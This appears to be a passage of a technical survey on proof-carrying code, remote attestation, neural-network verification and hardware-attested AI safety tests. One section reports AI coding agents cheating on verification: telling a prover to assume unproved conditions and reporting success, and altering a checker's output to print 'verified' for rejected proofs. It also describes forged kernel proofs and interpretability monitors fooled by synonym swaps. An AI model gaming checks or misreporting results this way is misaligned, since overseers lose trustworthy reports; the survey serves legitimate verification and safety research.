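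Line 12 of the printed listing apparently contains a misprint. It should add an integer from a pair to the running total, but reads memory at the address given by their sum. No rule in the policy turns the sum of two integers into a pointer, so the checker would reject the function as printed.

The note at the top of the loop is an invariant, a statement that is meant to hold on every pass. The producer writes it, so it may be false. The generator therefore treats it as an induction hypothesis and requires proofs that it holds on entry to the loop and that each pass preserves it. If the invariant is false, at least one of these conditions can't be proved.

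Necula proves that a program whose conditions hold never accesses an invalid address, whatever list it receives. This guarantee covers only the policy, so a function that ignored its list and always returned 0 would also pass.

An attacker gains nothing by altering the code or the proof. As Necula and Lee explain, altered code will probably produce different conditions, which the old proof does not prove. If somebody changes both and the check still succeeds, the new code is safe too, whereas binary attestation does not distinguish safe changes from unsafe ones.

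Policies can cover more than memory. In another of Necula's examples, a program may read local files and send data over the network, but may not send anything after reading a file. The generator keeps a history of these calls, and every send requires a proof that no read came before it. A similar policy could forbid the program that serves an AI model from writing a patient's question to disk.

### Packet filters in 1996 and 2026

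Necula and Lee tested the method on packet filters, small programs that examine each incoming network packet and decide whether to pass it to an application. Under their policy, a filter could read the packet and a scratch area, write only to the scratch area, and jump only forwards. It could not modify certain registers. Since a program that never jumps backwards cannot loop, the policy guaranteed that every filter would finish. They wrote four filters by hand in assembly language. The simplest accepted all internet packets, and the most complex looked for one destination port, whose position it computed from a byte in the packet.

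The kernel checked each filter's proof once, at load time, in 1 to 3 milliseconds. After that, the filters ran with no overhead. Necula and Lee found them faster than interpreted filters, filters with inserted memory checks, and filters written in the safe language Modula-3. The proofs were about three times the size of the code, and the proof checker was about five pages of C.

Producing the proofs was harder. Necula and Lee used a theorem prover they called "admittedly a toy". It took 5 to 10 seconds per filter when it needed no help, and when it could not finish a proof, the programmer had to add another fact about arithmetic. Liu, Meng and colleagues (2020), in *Confidential Attestation*, were pessimistic about larger programs, noting that a proof could be a thousand times larger than its code and that theorem provers could not handle blocks of more than about 10,000 instructions.

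Necula reports that proof-carrying code scales much better for policies that a programming language already enforces, such as memory safety. A compiler for a memory-safe language already has the type of every variable, so it can generate the invariants, and a simple prover can complete the proof. This worked for very large Java programs. For other policies, a person usually had to help, and the work grew with the complexity of the policy.

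The generator, the checker and the proof rules all belong to the trusted computing base, and much can go wrong there. The Linux kernel, for example, has a built-in analyser that checks small programs in a format called eBPF. It rejects some safe programs because it tracks each variable separately. *Keel* (Cai, Chang and Nagarakatte, 2026) describes a program that writes two records into an 800-byte buffer. The first record takes *u* bytes, and the program limits the second to 800 − *u*, so the total cannot exceed 800. The analyser works out only that each record takes between 0 and 800 bytes, so it allows for 1,600 bytes and rejects the program.

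Two research projects have extended the kernel so that a proof can settle such cases. In this example the proof has 33 steps and takes 852 bytes. But when Cai and colleagues formalised one project's checker, about 5,000 lines of C, they found 13 bugs. For some kinds of step, the checker accepted whatever conclusion the producer had written. Cai and colleagues showed that an attacker could forge a proof and get an unsafe program into the kernel.

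Their replacement, Keel, comes with a machine-checked proof that it accepts a certificate only if the condition holds. It is also 1.3 times faster than the checker it replaces. The proof covers neither the C compiler nor the part of the kernel that generates the conditions, so both remain in the trusted computing base.

### A trusted virtual machine

With proof-carrying code, the recipient checks a program that it will run itself. In remote attestation, the program runs on someone else's machine, so the check must happen there, and the remote verifier needs a reason to trust the result. Haldar and colleagues proposed semantic remote attestation to provide that reason. It relies on a trusted virtual machine, meaning a program that runs portable code, like the Java runtime, rather than a confidential virtual machine used in cloud computing. Ordinary hashes identify the virtual machine, its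 standard libraries and the software beneath it. The virtual machine then derives or enforces properties of the programs it runs and reports them to the verifier.

Portable code keeps its types and class structure, so the virtual machine can analyse a program before running it. The virtual machine can also monitor the program as it runs and execute analysis code that the verifier sends.

Haldar and colleagues built a prototype for a file-sharing protocol similar to Gnutella, in which computers accept each other's messages without checking them. An attacker could overwhelm a victim by answering everyone's searches with the victim's address. In the prototype, the verifier sent the virtual machine a small watcher program that examined outgoing messages. A machine announcing itself had to give its own address, and any file it offered had to exist. Exchanging 5,000 messages took 9.5 to 10.2 seconds,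 with or without the watcher. The same watcher worked with different versions of the file-sharing program, so nobody had to approve each version's hash.

A second prototype served a project that searches for large prime numbers on volunteers' computers. The project's server sent each virtual machine tests of speed and floating-point accuracy, and used the results to decide what work to assign. This evidence is weaker than the watcher's because the tests sample a machine's behaviour, whereas the watcher checks every message of the kinds it covers. The researchers also had no trusted hardware at the time, so the operating system was the root of their certificate chain.

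### One hash for many programs

The design works with any checking program. Let K be a public checker and φ a policy. A program *c* arrives later, and its owner may want to keep it secret. K checks *c* against φ, runs it only if it passes, and puts the policy and the result into the user-data field of a quote. The verifier can then conclude that the running program satisfies φ, provided that:

- the quote shows that K ran and accepted a program under φ;
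- K accepts only programs that satisfy φ;
- K runs the same program that it checked.

The verifier needs only one reference value, the hash of K, no matter how many times *c* is patched. Somebody has to examine each version of K only once, and Keel shows that a proof can cover much of that work. K must also load exactly the bytes it checked and prevent *c* from rewriting itself afterwards.

Until recently, arguments of this kind were informal. *Cerisier* (2026) provides a logic for proving guarantees about whole systems in which trusted, attested and unknown code interact. Its current version applies to capability machines, which are processors that let code access memory only through unforgeable tokens.

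Liu and colleagues applied the design to secret code. In one of their examples, several banks want to calculate a person's credit score together without revealing their customer data or their scoring method. A small public program, the bootstrap enclave, starts first, and all parties verify its hash. It receives the secret code and data over encrypted channels, checks the code against the agreed policy, and only then runs it on the data.

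Formal proofs were too large for the SGX enclaves of 2020, which had about 96 megabytes of usable memory. Liu and colleagues therefore had the producer's compiler insert run-time checks before sensitive operations such as memory writes, and arrange the code so that the checks were easy to find. The enclave only confirms that every check is present. The enclave's source code was about 2,000 lines long. Programs ran about 20% slower on average with every policy enabled, and about 10% slower without the protection against side channels. These policies limit how the scoring program can leak data, but they don't ensure that the score is fair or correct.

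In Imamura's proposed scheme, a checker in a TEE examines the secret code once, before deployment, and signs a verdict tied to the code's hash. Any machine that later attests the same hash can rely on that verdict. The producer can give the code and the proof to the checker as secret inputs, so the verifier sees neither, whereas in ordinary proof-carrying code the verifier receives both. If the secret code is source code, a second measured program has to compile it and attest which binary resulted. Imamura's prototype ran a security scanner for Python instead of a proof checker. A clean scan is much weaker evidence than a proof, since it shows only that the scanner found nothing.

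### Logical attestation in Nexus

For *Logical Attestation* (2011), Sirer, de Bruijn and colleagues built Nexus, an operating system in which programs vouch for one another in a formal logic. A typical statement, called a label, is "TypeChecker says isTypeSafe(PGM)". The logic records who made a statement without assuming it is true. If a component contradicts itself, only those that trust it can draw false conclusions as a result.

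They distinguish three grounds for trusting a program. Trust is axiomatic if it rests on an approved hash or a vendor's signature, analytic if someone has examined what the program can do, and synthetic if someone has rewritten or confined the program to make it safe. Proof-carrying code provides analytic trust, and the checks that Liu and colleagues insert provide synthetic trust.

In one example, a program may read a sensitive file only before a certain date and must not leak it. The owner could list the hashes of approved readers, or could instead rely on an analysis program that maps the channels through which running processes can send messages. Nexus identifies the analysis program by its hash. The disk and network drivers are separate processes in Nexus. If no chain of channels connects the reader to them, it cannot leak the file, and the owner can let it read the file without knowing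 what program it is.

A program requesting access to a file must construct a proof that the available labels satisfy the file's policy, and a guard only checks the proof. In a demonstration social network, this took about a millisecond, but only 20 processor cycles if the system had stored an earlier decision. A signed statement about a changing fact, such as that today is before 19 March, can become false. A Nexus clock therefore signs nothing and answers yes or no whenever a guard queries it. Unlike property certificates, these answers never need to be revoked.

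### AI agents as proof writers

*Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (2026) argues that verified software is rare mainly because writing proofs by hand takes so much work. AI models have sharply reduced that work. They make mistakes, but as *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) points out, a wrong proof does no harm if a reliable conventional checker rejects it.

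The agents need few specialised tools. *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* describes giving whole lemmas to Claude Code, a general-purpose coding agent, which writes complete proofs for the proof assistant Coq. *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (2026) describes agents that verify xv6, a small operating-system kernel. The project has 1.6 million lines of Rocq (the new name for Coq), mostly proofs that nobody needs to read as long as Rocq accepts them.

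Complete projects are harder than single proofs. In the tests reported in *Vero* (2026), GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model since succeeded by stronger ones, met 87.3% of the specifications when it wrote both code and proof, but it finished whole repositories less reliably. The agents tended to settle on an implementation early and then struggle with proofs that might have been easier if they had rewritten the code.

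In *The Prover Is the Judge* (Philipp, 2026), AI agents wrote security software, including encryption routines and network protocols, and an automatic prover confirmed 49,280 conditions. For one encryption scheme, a junior developer had needed about six weeks to write a comparable program and prove it free of run-time errors. With agents, the human supervisor spent about six hours. Philipp estimates that agents reduced supervision by a factor of 20 to 40, but calls this single comparison illustrative only. For most of the software, the proofs rule out errors such as reading beyond the end of a buffer, but do not show that the program computes the right result.

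Agents can also verify the checkers. Many verification tools pass their conditions to a large program called a solver and trust its answer. In *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (Philipp, 2026), agents wrote checkers for solver answers and proofs that the checkers are sound. The checkers certified all 3,726 answers needed to verify 20 packages of code, including the checkers' own code. The work also exposed faults in established tools, including a checker that accepted a refutation containing no reasoning.

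However, agents sometimes cheat. In the earlier project, an agent could not prove some conditions, so it told the prover to assume them and reported success. In the later project, an agent altered the function that prints the checker's verdict so that, under a certain setting, it printed "verified" for a rejected proof. The altered program still passed verification because the soundness proof did not cover the printed output. An attested checker would have the same weakness if its proof did not cover the code that writes the verdict into the quote.

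For each component, Philipp publishes a manifest of everything a user still has to trust. Nobody outside the agents' environment signs these manifests yet or ties them to the hash of a binary. Running the checker in a TEE could provide the link between manifest and hash.

### What a proof presupposes

A proof needs a formal policy, and a checker cannot verify that the policy expresses what people want. In Philipp's first project, an agent wrote software for SSH, a protocol for secure remote login, and swapped two fields in the formula for the encryption keys. Every proof succeeded because no specification covered the order of the fields. The mistake was discovered when the program exchanged its first encrypted packet with an independent implementation and decryption failed.

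*Modern Software Engineering with Verification Agents* (2026) proposes that engineers stop reading code and proofs and instead review a formal specification of perhaps 25 lines. This is far less work, but a short specification can omit important requirements. The specification for one of Philipp's checkers required only that it never accept a bad proof. Philipp notes that a checker could meet this requirement and still copy its input to a hidden channel. In a scheme like Imamura's, where the input is a company's secret code, such a checker would leak the code the scheme is meant to protect.

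The method also needs a semantics, an exact account of what each instruction does. Proofs hold only as far as this account matches the machine. Necula's example treats numbers as unlimited in size, though he notes that real registers wrap around at 2³². Philipp's proofs concern source code, so a compiler bug could invalidate them. They also do not cover secrets that leak through the time a calculation takes.

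Finally, the code needs structure, such as types, loop invariants and module boundaries, that lets a prover break one large claim into many small ones. Haldar and colleagues considered machine code too low-level for their virtual machine to analyse. Necula could handle machine code because its producer supplied the missing structure as annotations.

Conventional software around an AI model, including the program that loads the weights, can meet these requirements. *L3M* (Eisenach, George and colleagues, 2026) shows that even tools AI agents write for themselves can meet them. The weights are a harder case because, although a neural network's arithmetic has an exact semantics, its billions of numbers have no types or invariants to guide a proof.

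## What can be proved about a neural network

A neural network's arithmetic has a regular structure that a proof can use. A basic network alternates between computing weighted sums of its inputs and passing each sum through a simple function, such as the rectified linear unit, ReLU(*s*) = max(0, *s*), which replaces negative numbers with zero. Solvers built for neural networks use this structure to prove claims about every input in a region. Such a proof rules out a hidden trigger in that region, which testing can miss because it doesn't try every input.

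Solvers have proved properties of an image classifier with 138 million parameters, but they can't yet handle a complete large language model. They also work only on properties written as precise relations between the network's numerical inputs and outputs, which excludes most of what people mean by safe behaviour.

### How a proof covers every input

A solver looks for a counterexample, meaning an input in the region whose output violates the safety policy. If it can show that none exists, it has proved the property. Gokavarapu (2025), in *Proof-Carrying PWL Verification for ReLU Networks*, sets out the standard exact encoding. The weighted sums are already linear equations. A ReLU with input *s* and output *z* becomes a choice between two linear cases:

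(*s* ≤ 0 and *z* = 0) or (*s* ≥ 0 and *z* = *s*)

Take a network with two inputs, each between 0 and 1, that computes

*f* = ReLU(*x*₁ + *x*₂) − ReLU(*x*₁ − *x*₂).

The claim to prove is that *f* is never negative.

The method that requires the least computation finds a lower and an upper bound on each unit's output. The sum *x*₁ + *x*₂ lies between 0 and 2, so the first ReLU leaves it unchanged. The difference *x*₁ − *x*₂ lies between −1 and 1, so the second ReLU outputs something between 0 and 1. Therefore *f* is at least 0 − 1 = −1. This bound is true but too weak, because it combines two extremes that never occur together. The first unit outputs 0 only when both inputs are 0, and the second outputs 1 only when *x*₁ = 1 and *x*₂ = 0.

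A better bound keeps track of how each unit depends on the inputs. If a ReLU's input lies between a negative number *l* and a positive number *u*, its output never rises above the straight line from 0 at *s* = *l* to *u* at *s* = *u*. For the second unit, the line gives ReLU(*x*₁ − *x*₂) ≤ (*x*₁ − *x*₂ + 1)/2, so

*f* ≥ *x*₁ + *x*₂ − (*x*₁ − *x*₂ + 1)/2 = (*x*₁ + 3*x*₂ − 1)/2 ≥ −1/2.

Some solvers reach the same line through general optimisation software. They add a switch δ that equals 0 or 1, and require *z* ≥ 0, *z* ≥ *s*, *z* ≤ *u*δ and *z* ≤ *s* − *l*(1 − δ). Setting δ = 0 forces *z* = 0, and δ = 1 forces *z* = *s*. Letting δ take fractional values as well makes the problem easy to solve but less exact. With *l* = −1 and *u* = 1, adding the last two constraints gives 2*z* ≤ *s* + 1, which is the line above.

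Since −1/2 is still too low, the solver splits the problem on the sign of *x*₁ − *x*₂:

- If *x*₁ ≥ *x*₂, the second unit passes its input through, and *f* = (*x*₁ + *x*₂) − (*x*₁ − *x*₂) = 2*x*₂ ≥ 0.
- If *x*₁ ≤ *x*₂, the second unit outputs 0, and *f* = *x*₁ + *x*₂ ≥ 0.

The two cases cover the whole square, so *f* is never negative.

The first unit needed no split because its bounds had already settled which case applied. Another undecided unit would have doubled the number of cases to four. With *N* undecided units there can be 2^*N* cases, or 1,024 for ten units and about 10³⁰ for a hundred. Solvers therefore recompute the bounds after every split and drop each branch as soon as its bound is good enough to prove the property. If a solver runs out of time before it finishes, it returns "unknown".

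### What solvers could handle in 2026

An annual competition measures progress. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) reports on the latest round, which had 3,618 problems about 553 networks. The winner, α,β-CROWN, carries straight-line bounds through all the layers on a graphics processor and splits the problem into cases when necessary. It settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. The runner-up, which its developers built in two months with the coding agent Claude Code, settled 3,108.

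The winner's results on four sets of problems show how much difficulty varies:

| Network | Parameters | Property | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collision-avoidance advice for aircraft | 13,000 | Advice stays within set rules over a range of flight states | 139 proofs and 47 counterexamples in 186 problems |
| VGG-16, an image classifier | 138 million | The label survives small changes to chosen pixels | 18 proofs in 18 problems |
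| Two small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | The label survives a change of 1/255 in every pixel | 123 proofs in 200 problems |
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | Every point in a box of sentence codes gets the same class | 418 proofs and 662 counterexamples in 1,080 problems |

The number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. Some of the VGG-16 problems change only a single pixel, and when the input changes so little, most units stay on one side of zero, so the verifier doesn't have to split them into separate cases. Transformers, the design behind language models, are harder because they multiply quantities that both depend on the input, and straight-line bounds on such products are loose. The two transformers in the competition had only two or three layers and labelled about 60% of unaltered test images correctly.

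Other problems involve checking whether a controller keeps a simulated aircraft stable, whether a larger input always gives a larger output, or whether predicted settings for a power grid stay within its physical limits. An engineer can write each of these properties in full as a statement about numbers.

The sentence classifiers come closest to language-model safety. One was trained on medical queries and the other on questions about whether the user is talking to a robot. Other software first turns each sentence into an embedding, a list of 30 numbers. The designers generated paraphrases of a sentence, drew the smallest box containing their embeddings, and checked whether the classifier puts every point in the box in the right class. They suggest that a classifier verified this way could act as a guardrail, screening the inputs of a larger system. But the proof doesn't cover the software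 that computes the embedding, so a new paraphrase may land outside the box. A counterexample inside the box may also match no actual sentence.

The solvers make mistakes. Eight of the thirteen tools gave at least one answer that was wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. The winner had one such answer, and the fourth-placed tool had 94. On the vision transformers, the tool ACT reported proofs for all 200 problems, far more than the winner. Nobody found a counterexample, but the designers had filtered out images with easily found counterexamples and warned that the test might not expose faulty tools. ACT gave ten wrong answers elsewhere in the competition.

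A subtler problem is that many solvers reason about exact real numbers, while a deployed network rounds every intermediate result. Ladner and colleagues note that a result very close to the permitted limit can fall on either side of it, depending on the details of the computation. A quote that ties a proof to a running model should therefore identify the number format and the inference software as well as the weights, and the proof should leave a margin for rounding.

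### Certificates for a small checker

Anyone can confirm a counterexample reported by a solver by running the network on it. But when the solver reports that none exists, the user has to trust a large program written for speed. To avoid this, the solver can also produce evidence that a simple program can check, as in proof-carrying code.

For the network above, the evidence records the split and a few multipliers for each case. If *x*₁ ≥ *x*₂, multiplying the input constraint *x*₂ ≥ 0 by 2 gives 2*x*₂ ≥ 0, which is the claim. If *x*₁ ≤ *x*₂, adding *x*₁ ≥ 0 and *x*₂ ≥ 0, each multiplied by 1, gives *x*₁ + *x*₂ ≥ 0. The checker confirms that no multiplier is negative, that the sums give the claimed bound, and that the cases cover the whole region. The check doesn't depend on how the solver found the multipliers.

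Solvers can also show that a violation is contradictory. Suppose somebody asserts that *f* ≤ −1/10 is possible when *x*₁ ≥ *x*₂. The checker adds 2*x*₂ ≤ −1/10 to twice the constraint −*x*₂ ≤ 0 and gets 0 ≤ −1/10, which is false. In general, if the constraints on the variables *v* have the form *Av* ≤ *b*, a list of multipliers *y* refutes them when

*y* ≥ 0, *y*ᵀ*A* = 0 and *y*ᵀ*b* < 0.

Farkas's lemma, a theorem about linear inequalities, guarantees that such multipliers exist whenever the constraints have no solution. Gokavarapu proposes writing them as fractions so that the checker can use exact arithmetic and avoid rounding errors. For constraints on *d* variables, a refutation needs at most *d* + 1 nonzero multipliers. This limit applies to each case separately, so a proof with a million cases needs a million refutations.

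Working tools of this kind exist for small networks. *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* (2025) explains that a proof in Marabou, a long-established solver, consists of a tree of cases and applications of Farkas's lemma. Marabou's built-in checker is a C++ program that uses rounded arithmetic. According to *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025), researchers have also checked Marabou's proofs in Imandra, a language in which the checker itself can be formally proved sound. *PICID* (2025) describes only one formally verified checker and notes that it doesn't support basic optimisations, which limits it to small networks. PICID writes its proofs in a standard format that existing checkers can read.

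The best method in *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) reduced the size of proofs by 37 to 82% on average and the time to check them by 30 to 88%. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) proposes a proof in two parts. One part shows that a simplified network has the property, and the other shows that the simplified network allows for everything the original can do. In principle, this could help when a model has many quantised or fine-tuned variants. If one simplified network allows for all of them, the developer proves the property once and then needs only the second part for each variant.

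A different approach is to prove the solver's own code correct. *Proving Termination and Correctness of the Partitioning Engine* (2026) does this for one component of the solver VeRAPAk. The competition doesn't require proofs from its entrants yet, but Ladner and colleagues name that as a long-term goal.

An attested checker could verify such a certificate against secret weights, just as it would check secret code. The client would then know that the network satisfies the policy everywhere in the stated region, without trusting the developer, the solver or an evaluator.

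### Certificates based on how a network works

Some researchers hope to shorten proofs about language models by first using mechanistic interpretability to work out what the network does internally. For example, if a component finds the largest number in a list, a proof can use that fact instead of checking every input.

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues tested the idea in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024). They trained 151 small transformers to pick the largest of a few numbers and wrote 102 computer-assisted proof strategies, each of which gives a lower bound on a model's accuracy over all possible inputs. Running a model on every input gives its exact accuracy, but the number of inputs grows exponentially with the length of the list. With 64 possible numbers, there are already about 17 million lists of four. Shorter proofs relied on an explanation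 of how the model works, and a more faithful explanation gave a tighter bound. The main difficulty was the small errors that no explanation accounts for. A proof has to allow for all of them pushing the result in the worst direction, and they add up as the computation proceeds.

*BlockCert* (Andric, 2025) deals with larger models but proves much less. It copies each block of a transformer into a simple, readable program and issues a certificate with hashes of the files and the largest difference seen between the copy and the original. The weights are identical, so the differences come only from numerical details. The certificates for TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion parameters, are based on four short prompts and ten harder ones. Anyone can repeat the measurement, but the result applies only to those prompts.

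Andric also proved, in the proof assistant Lean, how the errors of single blocks combine. Suppose that block *i* differs from its copy by at most ε*ᵢ* on every input, and that block *j* stretches the distance between two inputs by a factor of at most *L*ⱼ. Then the outputs of the complete models differ by at most

Σ*ᵢ* ε*ᵢ* · ∏ⱼ₍ⱼ>*ᵢ*₎ *L*ⱼ.

The theorem is sound, but the measurements on a few prompts don't establish its first assumption. The bound is also extremely loose. For the five TinyLlama blocks that Andric tabulates, the calculated stretching factors range from 160,000 to 600,000. If all the blocks after the first had a factor of 160,000, the first block's error of 0.002 alone would add more than 10¹⁰⁰ to the bound. The largest difference Andric observed was about 2.

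Two studies from 2026 compute bounds over whole regions of inputs, one layer or component at a time. In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) examined the stand-in networks that researchers use to read a model's internal state. A stand-in approximates one layer with units that people can label. In their example, replacing one word with a synonym in a request about cultivating a pathogen changes the labels to ones about workplace culture, so an auditor who relied on the labels would let the request through. For an early layer of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, they certified that the stand-in's output stays within 1 of the true value in every coordinate, but the bounds for later layers were much worse.

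Retraining one stand-in cut its certified error by about 90%, but only two or three of the 20 most active labels were then certain to survive synonym substitution. This is partly because GPT-2 itself is sensitive to synonyms. Replacing a single word with a synonym changed its predicted next word in 21% of cases. Each certificate also starts separately from activations around one layer, so the certificates don't yet combine into a proof about the whole model.

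Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, studied attention heads, the components that select which earlier words a model draws on. Earlier research had put two heads in GPT-2's first layer in the same category. Zhang and colleagues proved that one head keeps its main focus under very small changes to the input on all 60 test prompts, but they could prove this for the other head on only one prompt. Tests on unaltered prompts had not revealed the second head's fragility. By the researchers' calibration, the changes were at most a few percent of the distance to the nearest different word, so the proofs cover no sentence except the original. In deeper layers, the method estimates one error term by sampling and applies a safety factor, so those results are weaker than a proof.

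### Hardness, size and specification

Three separate obstacles stand between these results and a proof that a language model is safe.

**Computational hardness.** In 2017, Katz and colleagues proved that verifying ReLU networks is NP-hard, so a method that was always fast would also quickly solve a large class of problems for which nobody knows a fast general method. In one set of competition problems, for example, each network encodes a logical formula. Half of the network evaluates the formula, and the other half detects inputs other than 0 and 1. Verifying the network therefore determines whether any combination of 0s and 1s makes the formula true.

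Verification is hard in the worst case, but developers can avoid much of the difficulty by training a network to be easy to verify, which lowers its accuracy. One competition classifier, trained to withstand changes of 2/255 per pixel, labelled 83.5% of test images correctly, and the solver could prove the label stable for 66%. For a similar network trained for changes of 8/255, the figures were 57% and 35%. A program called ReluSplitter does the opposite, rewriting a network so that it is harder to verify but still computes the same function.

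Ladner and Althoff write that solvers don't yet scale to a full language model. Bounds loosen from layer to layer, and language models have thousands of times more parameters than the transformers that are now hard for solvers. The largest network in the competition is a design from 2014, used in a benchmark from 2022.

The problem is worse for text, which has no natural small region of inputs like the slightly altered copies of an image. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) notes that a verifier that can only query the model must, in the worst case, try every string up to the chosen length. To avoid this, the verifier needs a set of inputs with a structure it can reason about, such as all strings that fit a certain grammar. Limiting how strongly a model may react to changes in its input would make proofs easier, but the same paper argues that such limits stop a transformer from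 focusing sharply on one word, which many tasks require.

Size is the obstacle most likely to shrink with better methods and faster hardware.

**Specification.** More computing power doesn't help if nobody can write the property down formally. For example, deceiving is usually understood to mean trying to make someone believe what the speaker thinks is false. Formalizing "does not deceive" for a language model would require a rule for reading beliefs off its internal numbers, a definition of what it is trying to do, and a model of how the listener will understand the reply. There is no accepted formula for any of these.

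A developer can use a measurable stand-in, such as "a second model never rates the reply as deceptive", which a solver could in principle prove. But deceptive replies that the second model fails to detect would also satisfy this rule, and a model trained to satisfy it might learn to produce them.

*Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* (Koomullil, 2026) distinguishes verifying that a diagnosis is correct from verifying that a stated calculation holds. Koomullil, who works for a company that develops such certificates, does not attempt the first, which "requires a formalization of the world". An example of the second is verifying that retrieved documents support exactly 82.3% of the weighted claims in an answer. A proof assistant can check this calculation, but the result depends on a language model having correctly split the answer into claims and matched them to documents.

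### The dispute over provably safe AI

Some researchers want AI safety to rely mainly on mathematical proof. Tegmark and Omohundro argued in *Provably Safe Systems: The Only Path to Controllable AGI* (2023) that testing can't protect people from a system cleverer than its testers, but even a superintelligence can't do what is mathematically impossible. They proposed using AI to extract what a network has learned, rewrite it as ordinary code, and prove that the code meets its requirements, since they didn't expect anyone to verify a giant network directly. Hardware would then run only code that has a valid proof. They expected AI to do the hard work of finding proofs, which people could check with simple programs.

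*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) sets out a broader programme with three parts: a world model that describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings, a specification that defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that produces a certificate that the system meets the specification according to the world model. The guarantee may be probabilistic, such as a limit on the chance of harm.

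Dickson replied in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that a proof concerns symbols, while people want to know what happens in the physical world. Dickson argued that the most important threats involve biology, human behaviour and society, which nobody can model in enough detail, and that nobody can take the measurements needed to apply such a model. Dickson also doubted that AI would improve enough to fix this before the dangers arrived.

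A proof that a DNA synthesiser never makes a dangerous pathogen would have to define which DNA sequences are dangerous, which depends on how each one behaves in the human body. A proof that the synthesiser never makes a sequence on a given list is feasible because it involves only the machine's software and the list. This second proof is useful, but it doesn't cover dangerous sequences missing from the list.

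Supporters accept that the guarantee depends on the model. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (Ammann, 2025) defended the approach as a way to get quantitative safety guarantees relative to stated assumptions, rather than certainty about the world. Engineers rely on such guarantees for bridges and aircraft. A cautious model can also leave out detail by assuming the worst about whatever it doesn't describe. This answer is persuasive for a system with a narrow job and few ways to affect the world, but much less so for a general assistant, because assuming the worst about what readers might do with a reply would forbid almost every reply.

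Later work has partly supported both sides. Tegmark and Omohundro were right that AI would make proofs much easier to produce, since agents now verify operating-system code and write competitive solvers. But their plan also needs a way to turn a large network into readable code. *BlockCert* only copies the weights into another format, and the compact proofs only cover networks that find the largest of a few numbers.

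Some developers apply proof to the actions a network requests instead of to the network itself. In Koomullil's design, a language model proposes an action, and a small verified program allows the action only if it meets written conditions. In a test on a simulated file system, this design blocked 67% of the unsafe actions that Koomullil inserted and no harmless ones, while a list of forbidden patterns blocked 28% of the unsafe actions. The log of the actions that got through showed which conditions still had to be extended.

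## Safety tests run inside attested hardware

Nobody can yet prove that a large language model behaves safely, so developers and regulators rely mostly on tests. Readers of a test report have to trust that the tester used the stated model and questions and reported the result honestly. Attested hardware can replace much of this trust. A measured program inside a TEE runs the test, and the hardware signs a quote that covers both the program and the score. A remote reader can then check the claim "model M scored R on test T". How much readers can learn from the score about M's behaviour in use still depends on how good the test is.

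### How the hardware signs a score

The method is the same as for a single attested reply. The measured program puts every question to the model, marks the answers and calculates the score, and the quote's user-data field holds a hash of this record:

(type of test, H(M), H(T), R)

Any number of verifiers can check the same quote, and none of them needs to see the weights or the questions.

*LAMINATOR* (Duddu, Järvinen and colleagues, 2024) presents a framework for producing such statements. Companies such as Google and Hugging Face already publish "model cards", short documents that describe a model's training and test results, but readers have to trust the contents. The framework produces cards whose entries carry a hardware signature.

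Laminator runs ordinary Python programs in SGX enclaves, and each enclave's measurement covers the program and its machine-learning library. The model weights and test questions come from a disk that the host controls. If the program hashed a file and later read it again, the host could swap the file in between, so Laminator reads each file into protected memory and hashes it in the same pass. The verifier also keeps a list of which enclaves may sign which types of statement, because the hardware signs whatever score an enclave supplies.

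Laminator offers six types of attestation:

| Attestation | What the enclave does | What the signature covers besides the result |
|---|---|---|
| Data distribution | Measures, for example, the share of women in the training data | Hash of the training data |
| Training | Trains the model | Hashes of the data, settings, architecture and finished weights |
| Accuracy | Marks the model's answers to a test set | Hashes of the model and test set |
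| Fairness | Compares, for example, how often the model rejects men and women | Hashes of the model and test set |
| Robustness | Alters test inputs to mislead the model, then marks its answers | Hashes of the model and altered test set |
| Single output | Runs the model on one input | Hashes of the model, input and output |

Unlike a solver's proof, the robustness attestation covers only one set of altered inputs.

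Attestations combine through the hashes they share. Suppose a bank's model refuses someone a loan. One attestation ties the refusal to model M and the applicant's data, and another gives M's accuracy on test set T. Two more show that M was trained on dataset D and that 48% of the people in D are women. No calculation can show that T is a suitable test for loan decisions. For such claims, Duddu and colleagues rely on a certificate from a trusted organisation.

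The overhead of attestation was measured on an Intel processor with six classifiers of 12,000 to 15 million parameters. The figures compare the time spent hashing and signing with the time for the rest of the job, so they exclude any slowdown from the enclave itself. Attesting an accuracy test added at most 0.35%. For the larger of two models that classify film reviews, the test took almost 109 minutes and the attestation took 0.14 seconds. Attesting a training run added at most 0.32%, and attesting the make-up of a dataset added 0.36% to 2.05%.

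Attesting single outputs adds proportionally more overhead, from 40 to 3,955%, because the hardware takes about 30 milliseconds to produce a quote and the smallest classifier takes less than one to produce an output. An enclave can reduce this overhead by creating a signing key when it starts, attesting that key once and signing each output in software. Duddu and colleagues report overheads of 0.17 to 1.17% for this method, but these are ratios mislabelled as percentages. For the smallest model, the method adds 0.88 milliseconds to a 0.75-millisecond job, which is 117%. The correct range is 17 to 117%, and most of it comes from rehashing the weights for every input. A server that keeps the model in memory could hash the weights once.

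If a language model takes seconds to write a reply, even a full quote would add little delay. Laminator handles classifiers. In *Towards Verifiable ML Properties using Trusted Hardware*, Duddu presents PAL\*M as its counterpart for large generative models.

### From an audit to an audited answer

A signed score is useful to a customer only if the customer's answers come from the model that earned it. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, designed a protocol that makes this link when the developer won't share the weights and the auditor won't share the questions:

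1. **Preparation.** This step is optional. A TEE starts, creates an encryption key and includes the public half in a quote. The developer checks the quote and sends the model M encrypted under that key. The TEE rounds the weights to get a smaller model M_q, signs the pair H(M), H(M_q), and returns M_q in encrypted form.
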